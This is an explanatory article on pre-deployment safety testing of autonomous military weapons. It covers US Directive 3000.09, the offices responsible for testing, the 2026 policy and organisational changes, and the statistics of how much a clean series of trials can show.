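# Safety testing of autonomous military systems before deployment, and why no single test is conclusive

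## What is tested, and what counts as an intended operating environment

Safety testing of an autonomous military system is meant to find out, before an armed force uses the system, how often and in what conditions it will do something its users did not intend. These systems are chiefly weapons that can select and attack a target without further action by the person who switched them on. Manufacturers and armed forces gather several kinds of evidence: scores on recorded sensor data, simulation runs, live trials on ranges, statistical arguments based on all of these, and the service records of similar weapons. Each kind covers some conditions well and others hardly at all, so no single test is conclusive.

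The best-documented public rules are American. Their main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which replaced a 2012 edition in 2023.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and old weapons meet it. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) includes anti-radiation missiles, which home on the emissions of enemy radars, as well as missile interceptors and even landmines. The department nonetheless excludes mines from the directive, along with cyber tools, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers to the target by hand.

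An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon monitored by a person who can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition of the policy.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one whose users intend it to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The typical example is a "fire and forget" homing missile. A pilot chooses an aircraft and launches the missile, which then steers itself to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, so a munition set to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous. Scharre considers this distinction the most significant clarification in the 2023 text.

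The department also calls a munition semi-autonomous when its seeker switches on only after launch, provided that tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view at that moment. The classification therefore depends partly on the munition's surroundings. If an unexpected vessel drifts into view, the same munition may home in on it even though nobody selected it.

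Governments define autonomy differently. As Lundgren and Wood recount, the British defence ministry in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could therefore state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons close to the American one. Lundgren and Wood think the American definition is too broad for most purposes because it covers so many different kinds of machine. The breadth is less of a problem for testing. An interceptor that follows fixed rules and a drone that runs a neural network need different tests, but testers of either have to establish what the machine will attack when no person is choosing its targets.

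The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones and unarmed undersea vehicles. These can still collide with something, enter waters they should have stayed out of, or report a fishing boat as a warship. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore advises test teams to apply the directive's principles to all autonomous systems as good practice. The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that only recommends targets to a commander.

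That exclusion could matter more in future. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, a Pentagon official insists that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same story describes revised targeting doctrine, approved that April, which foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor. (The official's statement fits with Aegis only if "AI technologies" means something narrower than autonomy in the directive's sense.)

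### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines "failure" broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattack, jamming, spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

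Under this definition, a weapons tester has to account for sabotage and careless users, which an engineer testing a water pump could reasonably leave to others. If a decoy draws a missile away from its target, the missile has failed, even if every component met its specification. If a tired operator misreads the display and activates the wrong mode, that is also a failure, and the tester has to examine the display and the training as well as the missile.

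An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile failure is an unintended engagement if the missile turns towards an airliner, but not if it loses guidance and falls into an empty sea. Because the definition depends on intent, a trial can provide evidence for or against the weapon only if someone wrote down beforehand which targets the commander wanted attacked, where, and until when.

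The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited the term "unintended engagement" to force "resulting in damage". The department dropped those words in 2023, so an unintended shot at a friendly aircraft now seems to count even if it misses. If this reading is right, the change is useful for testers, because near misses are also evidence about a system's safety.

Neither edition requires a weapon that never errs. The 2023 text defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon cannot meet the standard simply by never firing. As Scharre puts it, "Zero failures is not expected." Testing therefore has to estimate how often failures occur, so that officials can compare that rate with the level they are prepared to accept.

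### Verification, validation and the two stages of testing

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in its real setting or, in the manual's words, "in the most realistic environment achievable". For a simple machine the two are nearly the same, because engineers can write down everything it has to do, but an autonomous machine can meet its specification and still not do what its users need.

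The Department of Defense illustrates this with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool and avoid everything else in its workspace. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". Engineers can remove the contradiction by listing the objects the arm must not touch, but the list cannot include everything that might turn up on the bench. An arm built to that specification could pass verification and still knock over an unlisted object. Only validation would catch the mistake, and only if the validators happened to put such an object in the workspace.

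Developmental testing takes place during the design and engineering stage, when both the manufacturer and the government look for faults and check the system against its specifications. In the operational testing stage, typical military users work with a production-representative system (one built like those the factory will deliver) under realistic conditions. Verification happens mostly in developmental testing and validation mostly in operational testing, but the division is not strict, and a good developmental test will often show that the specification itself was wrong.

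In the past the stages followed one another, each informing a milestone decision. The department now wants them to overlap and to continue after fielding, largely because developers of software-heavy systems may issue updates weekly or daily. It admits that the speed of testing conflicts with its quality, because testers have to supply results quickly enough to influence the design without making their conclusions less credible.

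### The operating environment as a list of factors

To judge whether a test is realistic, testers need to describe the intended operating environment, meaning the terrain, weather, traffic, signals, targets and enemy action in which the system is meant to work. A practical way is to break the environment into factors and state a range for each. The table shows part of such a description, with invented values, for an imaginary drone that searches for armoured vehicles with a camera.

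| Factor | Range in the description | What can go wrong outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and weather | Dry, 5 to 40 °C, no fog | Fog lowers contrast and shortens the camera's useful range |
| Terrain | Open desert, few buildings | Trees hide part of a vehicle's outline |
| Light | Full daylight | Long shadows at dusk change apparent shapes |
| Sensor angle | Camera looks down at 30 to 60 degrees | From directly above, a truck may resemble an armoured vehicle |
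| Civilians present | No civilian traffic within 2 km | Buses and tractors become possible false targets |
| Communications | Continuous link to an operator | Nobody can call off an attack after the link drops |
| Enemy countermeasures | Satellite-navigation jamming, simple decoys | Heated or moving decoys imitate real vehicles |

A test result holds for the conditions that produced it. If a weapon fails at different rates in different conditions, its overall failure rate is a weighted average:

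P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

Suppose the drone makes one unintended engagement in 1,000 attacks in clear air and one in 10 in fog. Where fog accompanies 1% of attacks, the overall rate is about 2 in 1,000. Where fog accompanies half of them, it is about 50 in 1,000. The drone is the same in both places, and has become some 25 times more dangerous because somebody moved it. "This weapon is safe" is therefore an incomplete sentence until someone adds the list of conditions, and also how common each condition will be. (Testing every combination of factors is another matter, since the combinations soon outnumber any affordable series of trials.)

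The last row of the table differs from the others because enemies, unlike fog, respond to the weapon. An enemy who has lost vehicles to a drone will look for ways to make it miss. In 2012 the Department of Defense called for weapons that would function "against adaptive adversaries"; in 2023 it added that these adversaries would be taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The addition makes explicit that countermeasures belong in the description of the intended operating environment. It also means that testers need not try every conceivable countermeasure, but someone has to judge which ones an enemy could actually carry out.

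The Department of Defense uses such descriptions to limit what an approval covers. Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for certain missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures, and a version that differs substantially in any of these can need a new review. The 2012 edition already required the weapon itself to complete an engagement within a period consistent with its users' intentions, or else to stop or ask an operator. The 2023 edition adds limits on geographic area and other relevant environmental constraints. Scharre reads this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and place. A complete test programme therefore also tests the weapon at these limits, where it should stop.

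No list will be complete, however. The Department of Defense concedes in its manual that the details of the situations an autonomous system may meet are fundamentally unknown when engineers write the requirements. This was always true of weapons, but it used to matter less because a person was at the controls.

### What removing the operator changes

Military planners have long left many assumptions out of their written concepts of operation because they could rely on people to infer them. For example, a pilot does not need written instructions to know that a column of vehicles with red crosses on the roofs is not the target described in the briefing. For an autonomous system, someone has to turn each such assumption into a requirement that a designer can build and a tester can check.

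The department describes the work that passes from person to machine as a four-step loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In its example, an undersea vehicle observes through sensors such as sonar, and its software turns the signals into digital data. It orients by comparing the data with an internal model of the world, for instance to recognise an object or to notice that something has changed since the last pass. It decides by choosing among possible actions within its limits of time and energy. It acts by turning, signalling or, if armed, attacking. Observing and acting involve the physical world, but orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, where testers cannot see them without special instruments.

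Testing each step separately is not enough, because an error in one step carries into the next. A slightly miscalibrated sensor gives the recognition software a distorted picture, which leads to a sound decision about the wrong object. Parts can also interfere with one another, as when a vehicle's acoustic communications disturb its sonar. The department warns that an integrated system can fail even when every component is "fully functioning", and that testers can overrate a system if they feed each component ideal inputs without the noise and delay of real hardware.

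A human operator would catch some of these errors by noticing that the picture makes no sense. With little or no human oversight, that "sanity check" may be missing, so the department concludes that responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators also make mistakes, and human error comes first in the directive's list of causes of failure. But testers of an autonomous weapon have to find out whether the software will cope with situations they could leave untried on a crewed weapon, where they assumed a trained person would cope.

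### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

American policy has changed on how much testing should establish before a weapon goes into service. Both editions of the directive prescribe rigorous verification and validation, realistic developmental and operational testing, and training and doctrine for users. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that these measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, keep to their users' intentions and are robust against failure. In 2023 it changed "will ensure" to "will provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls "a softer requirement".

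That is hard to dispute as a reading of the words. The rules for senior review changed in a similar way. In 2012 the reviewing officials had to "ensure" that a weapon met the listed conditions, and since 2023 they have had to "verify" it. But the Department of Defense did not make the change consistently. The section on testing still says its purpose is "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In the same revision, the department also made several demands stricter, for example by tightening the geographic limit and adding a check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

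The older wording arguably implied a guarantee that testing cannot provide, because no list of conditions is complete and the enemy adapts. "Sufficient confidence" is closer to what a tester can honestly report, but the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

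The wording may change. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story.

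## Who tests what: manufacturers, armed forces and independent evaluators

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By then, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the Secretary of Defense had to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, which he must then review every year. The directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank. (The memorandum calls him the Secretary of War. The department took "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.)

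It is unclear whether the updated directive has appeared. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists several deadlines that officials in charge of drone programmes set that winter. None is for a new directive, but this is little evidence either way. The 2023 edition is still the best guide to who does what, though a newer one may have reassigned some duties.

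### From contract to fielding

If the US Army wanted to buy the imaginary desert drone and let it attack any tank of a given model, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive. The Army would have to submit it to a panel of three senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. The reviewers at that stage are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Army can show them only a design, a concept for using it and a plan for testing it, because there are no results from a finished drone yet.

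If they approve, the manufacturer produces most of the early evidence. Its engineers collect and label images of tanks, train the recognition software, and test it first on recorded pictures and later on prototypes. The programme manager, the Army official who runs the purchase and answers for its cost and schedule, receives the company's reports and arranges the government's own developmental tests.

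The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates developmental testing, with authority that varies by programme. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for autonomous systems and systems that use AI, lets the under secretary approve the developmental test strategy of certain very large programmes. For the other programmes under developmental test oversight, the under secretary independently analyses the test data and advises the official who decides whether each may continue.

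Responsibility for writing requirements is also split. The under secretary oversees testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing the parts that do. The drone's airframe would come under one office's guidance and its recognition software under the other's, but a fault may well lie in how the two work together. The directive does, however, tell the offices to collaborate on tools.

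Operational testing passes to another organisation. Each service has its own operational test agency, separate from the programme manager. For the drone, the Army's agency would plan the trials, have ordinary soldiers operate it and judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. Under the 2024 manual, such agencies should measure how often a system performs its task correctly, how often it performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds to its users. They also assess how well people can interpret the software's decisions. The agencies need not generate all the evidence themselves. They should make the most of all relevant data, and the manual's first example is the contractor's own testing.

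The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the services, oversees the trials that the service agencies run. The director sets standards for realistic operational testing and approves the test plans of major programmes and any others on the office's oversight list. For systems on that list, the director also evaluates whether the results give enough confidence that the developers have minimised failures.

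If the drone is too cheap to count as a major programme and nobody has designated it for oversight, the directive does not require anyone outside the Army to approve its operational test plan. The Army must still test it, because the testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. But small, inexpensive drones, which the department now wants in large numbers, may be tested without that outside approval.

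When testing is complete, the Army returns to the senior officials for approval. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who handles buying and maintaining equipment, has now replaced the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering among the reviewers. This is slightly odd, because the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing but takes part only in the earlier decision, when there are hardly any results. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does not approve the weapon at either stage.

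Both testing officials have representatives in the working group that supports the reviewers, alongside lawyers, acquisition staff, AI specialists and officers of the Joint Staff. All members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so the manufacturer's staff cannot join. The group only advises, so the reviewers can approve the drone even if the independent testers tell them that the evidence is weak.

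The directive defines fielding as making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Sending a dozen experimental Army drones to a war zone for soldiers to use counts as fielding, but flying them in an exercise does not. After fielding, commanders must use the drones in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval, and the Army must watch for changes that call for new tests.

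### What the senior officials have to verify

The directive gives the reviewers a list of seven items at each stage. The lists overlap without matching, as a comparison by subject shows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that they can do so, and can follow the law of war and the rules of engagement |
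| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps engagements within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design addresses and minimises failures | Safeguards are in place, as is monitoring of changes in environment, data and use |
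| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess the weapon under such conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Users have adequate training and doctrine, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
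| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Before fielding, reviewers have to verify that the tests assess the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, with a rigour that matches the harm an unintended engagement could do. This testing item sets no pass mark. A drone that attacked the wrong object once in 50 engagements and one that did so once in 5,000 could both satisfy it. Reviewers would have to weigh that difference under another item, presumably safety or law.

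Reviewers check the drone's time and area limits on paper before development, but the list for the second review leaves them out. The directive's general policy requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon keeps to its limits, so a careful reviewer would still ask for the results. But a reviewer who checked only the listed items could approve the drone without having seen whether it stops at the edge of its search area.

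The AI principles in the table, which the department adopted in 2020, are that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these are easier to test than others. "Reliable" means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested for those uses throughout its life. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which a test team can try. It is harder to establish in a trial whether the relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, as "traceable" requires.

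### Exempt weapons and the urgent-need waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a crewed platform, or a base with people on it, against equipment such as incoming missiles, when attacks come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
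- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

Aegis fits the exemption for crewed platforms because it defends its own ship against missiles under the crew's supervision. The directive does not explain the exemptions, but they seem to favour uses in which a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander or in which a person has a chance to intervene. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still be tested and reviewed for legality.

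The exemptions depend on how the armed force intends to use the weapon. An automatic gun that shoots down drones over a base would be exempt from the review if an operator supervises it, but the Army would need approval if it intended the same gun to fire at people. Commanders may not move a weapon from an exempt use to a non-exempt one without that approval.

The directive requires a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not require anyone outside the programme to confirm that decision. A service can ask the working group for advice if it is unsure, but the group may never contact a service that is confident in a mistaken exemption.

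Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date. The waiver covers the senior review and its checklists, but the separate sections that require testing and a legal review stay in force, so an urgently needed drone must still be tested. However, the reviewers no longer have to examine the results before the drone is fielded, and the Army, which wants it quickly, decides how much testing is enough unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the programme.

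The Emerging Technology Observatory catalogues legislative language under which the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any such waiver. The Secretary must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. Congress would at least learn how often the department uses the exception, although the weapon could already be in service by the time the notice arrived.

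### The maker's knowledge and the tester's access

The organisations in this chain want different things. The manufacturer knows the software better than anyone and earns money if the Army buys it. It can give too favourable a picture without falsifying anything, by reporting the tests that went well at greater length than the others or by tuning the drone to the conditions in which it expects the Army to test it.

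The Army is under pressure to field the drone because it asked for it, argued for its budget and may have soldiers under attack who could use it. Pressure also comes from above the Army. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which NDTV described, warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Army's test agency is separate from the programme office, but its commander and the programme manager both work for the Army. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is less exposed to these pressures but also less involved with the software.

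An outside tester can judge a conventional shell by firing a few hundred and seeing what happens, but recognition software is harder to judge from outside. As the Department of Defense explains in the manual, the software derives its decision rules from patterns in its training data, rather than having engineers write them by hand. Training it again on the same data can produce a different model. The developer may also compress the model to fit the drone's small processor, which can change how it behaves. A tester therefore needs the version that flies on the drone and a record of where it came from.

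Suppose the drone attacks a mock-up of a bus in a trial. Testers with access to the training images might discover that very few of them show large vehicles from directly above. They could then test the drone on lorries, fire engines and mobile homes, and the manufacturer could add the missing kind of image to the training data. Testers who have only the finished drone would have to guess what else it might attack.

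The manual calls for much of this information. Programmes are to document the history, quality and limitations of their data, and testers may examine the recognition model on its own, including how it learned. Government testers should also hold an independent set of test data that the developer never sees. But a company is likely to treat its model and training data as trade secrets, and the government can insist on seeing them only if the contract gives it that right.

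This makes the date of the contract important, because the Army can make access a condition of the sale while several companies are still competing. After it has chosen one, it has to negotiate with a supplier who has no competitor and a strong incentive to charge for extras. Under the manual, operational testers therefore contribute to the acquisition contract, which means they have to know what they will need before they have seen the product. The contract also matters for the senior review, where the Army has to show before fielding that someone can reprogram the weapon quickly. Without the necessary rights, only the manufacturer can do this.

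Contracts have also become contentious over how the Pentagon may use suppliers' AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It also reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), and by September the dispute was in federal court.

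The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers because trial results become unreliable if a supplier quietly updates the model afterwards. The "any lawful use" rule is less helpful. When a company refuses to license its software for a purpose, the refusal may be evidence of what the software is fit for. If contracts no longer contain such restrictions, the department has to find the software's limits through its own testing.

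### Fewer people to check the evidence

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the directive and the manual, which both predate the cut, the office sets standards for operational trials and for data collection after fielding, reads and approves test plans, evaluates results, rules on requests to deviate from the manual and helps decide when a changed system needs more testing. With fewer people, it can oversee fewer programmes or look at each one less closely.

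The cut reduces the number of people outside the services who examine trial results. It does not by itself mean fewer trials, because the services have the same duty to test as before. Army soldiers would still fly the imaginary drone, and Army analysts would still write a report. But a specialist with no stake in the purchase would be less likely to read the test plan early enough to object that nobody had scheduled a flight in fog.

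In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the 10 included weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

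The numbers are small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. The guidelines are also weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, described their source as a memo rather than a department instruction. Still, reviewers must verify that there is a plan for monitoring before they let an autonomous weapon into service, so it is not encouraging that three officials in 10 could not say whether their projects would have any monitoring.

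The auditors also looked at the division that helps teach the department's staff about the guidelines. The Pentagon authorised 10 posts for it in 2023 but had filled three by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the new command

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems across all national security agencies. It gives the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for this work. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

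New methods would fill a gap in the 2024 manual, which concentrates on supervised learning (software learning from labelled examples). The manual excludes reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, until testers have mature procedures for them. But the memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Unless someone has already written procedures for testing those models, programmes that use them will have to invent their own.

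The choice of the National Security Agency matters because its expertise is in communications and computer security, and the memorandum gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation no part in writing the methods. The methods may therefore be stronger on whether an intruder can tamper with a model than on whether a drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor. However, the memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including outside a system's intended operating conditions, so a test programme that stayed entirely within those conditions would not satisfy the definition.

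Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Klare considers it more cautious than the administration's earlier policy and quotes its passage on testing, but that passage does not specify how much testing is needed. For weapons, much depends on the updated directive. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that updating the directive rapidly could put service members and allies at risk, and asked how the department would limit the danger if it compressed testing.

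While that update was due, the department was also reorganizing the offices that buy and try out drones. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* at the start of July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment throughout the armed forces. "We will fuse procurement with operations at scale", he said (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

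The command is still a plan. According to the November memo that Vincent obtained, its organisers want to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. They also intended to consult Congress by the end of 2026 on the authority to buy equipment. If Congress does not pass legislation, they wrote, the secretary can delegate authority he already has. The command's mission statement, as Vincent quotes it from the memo, includes building unmanned capabilities rapidly and at scale and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention testing or safety.

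Responsibility for testing is shifting. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a lawyers' guide to the reorganisation published by National Law Review, associates the portfolio manager with developmental testing and a joint task force with operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further and give a new robotics command its own operational test authority, though the guide notes that this provision was only in the Senate version and might not survive.

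This arrangement has some merit. People who fight with drones know how enemies jam them and how tired soldiers misuse them, and they can report faults to the engineers within days. US Special Operations Command is also a precedent for a command buying its own equipment, and its commander has the same testing duties under the directive as the heads of the services.

A task force that tests a drone, trains people to use it and then deploys it has a conflict of interest, because it must judge a weapon it is waiting for. The older arrangement at least gave the test agency and the programme manager separate tasks within a service. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could still provide an outside opinion if the smaller office puts the drone on its oversight list. The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, among other things, by the 2028 financial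 year, so there will be many weapons to evaluate.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Where another part of the government has already accepted a test result, officials must use it to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues.

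Reusing evidence saves time, and it loses nothing when both the system and the setting are identical. But two bases can face the same model of drone in very different surroundings. A jammer or interceptor that is harmless in an empty desert might endanger aircraft near a city, and the person approving it has to notice that the existing results came from the desert. The process does not encourage officials to delay approval for a closer look. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, while neither ExecutiveGov nor the department's own release mentions a similar duty for an official who approves one. The release, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, does say that the memo authorises no compromises to public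 safety.

*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of the memo by 10 November, so some details may have changed. The memo still matters to weapons testers because many counter-drone weapons probably fall under the exemption for defending bases, and those weapons get no senior review to catch what a hurried safety review missed.

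### Legal reviews and rules outside the United States

The counter-drone memo also speeds up legal reviews, which officials should generally complete within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Many countries must carry out such reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify.

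Lawyers cannot complete such a review from the design alone. The law of war forbids indiscriminate weapons, including those that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. Whether an attacker can do this with a rifle depends mostly on the person holding it, but with the desert drone it depends on how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what light and at what angle. Only testers can supply those error rates, and their results apply only to the conditions they tried.

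This is presumably why the American directive calls for two legal reviews. The preliminary review, before formal development, can establish whether the planned use would be unlawful even if the drone worked perfectly, and the later one can take account of its performance in trials. The 10-day target for counter-drone weapons is compatible with this process as long as officials start counting the days after they receive the test results. The target gives them time to read the evidence but hardly any time to request more.

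Britain has joined the protocol, so Article 36 binds it too. Its Ministry of Defence also has a general AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*, which covers AI in weapons and elsewhere. The American directive covers only weapons, whether or not they use AI. An interceptor that follows fixed rules therefore comes under the directive but may well fall outside JSP 936. JSP 936 does cover software that only recommends targets to a commander, which the directive leaves out.

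NATO governments adopted common principles for military AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, which closely follows the American one, each application should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses throughout its life. But the alliance leaves most weapons testing to its members, so the same principle can lead to quite different trials in different countries.

The United Nations expert group that agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in 2026 has addressed testing only in general terms, in its 2019 guiding principles. The principles make risk assessment and mitigation part of designing, developing, testing and deploying weapons that use emerging technologies, and they restate the duty to review new weapons. They are not binding and contain no test method or acceptable failure rate. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign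 groups want binding regulation or a ban. A treaty that allowed autonomous weapons only if they rarely attacked the wrong target would be hard to verify, because few states would let a rival examine their recognition software or test results.

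## What a series of trials can prove statistically

Suppose the Army's testers have full access to the imaginary desert drone. They fly it against mock-up vehicles 60 times, and each time it attacks only what its commander intended. A drone that never errs would produce this record, but so would one that attacks the wrong object once in 50 flights on average, in about three out of ten such series.

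### How much a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance of an unintended engagement in one trial. If p stays the same throughout and no trial affects another, the chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers choose a confidence level C, often 95%, and exclude every value of p that would have produced their clean record with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

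(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

The lowest value they can exclude is the confidence bound. Solving for p gives 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n), which for 60 clean trials at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. The drone may be much better than that, but the 60 flights leave open the possibility that it attacks the wrong thing about once in 20 times. (At 95% confidence, 3/n is a good approximation to the bound.)

The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were 4.9%, only one in 20 series of 60 flights would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this drone's rate is below 4.9%, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the first flight.

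Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean trials that testers need, n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to exclude | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Excluding a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many flights. The number also depends on the confidence level chosen. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, notes that 95% and 99% are widely used but that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. Since the American directive sets no figure for "sufficient confidence", one programme could stop after 69 flights without a failure (50% confidence) and another after 459 (99%), and both could report that they had excluded a failure rate of 1%.

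If one trial fails, the testers have to add the probability of exactly one failure to the left-hand side:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C

If one failure is allowed, ruling out an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 473 trials instead of 299. Testers should decide before they start how many failures to allow. If they plan 299 trials but extend the series to 473 after seeing one failure, the chance of passing a drone that errs in 1% of attacks rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

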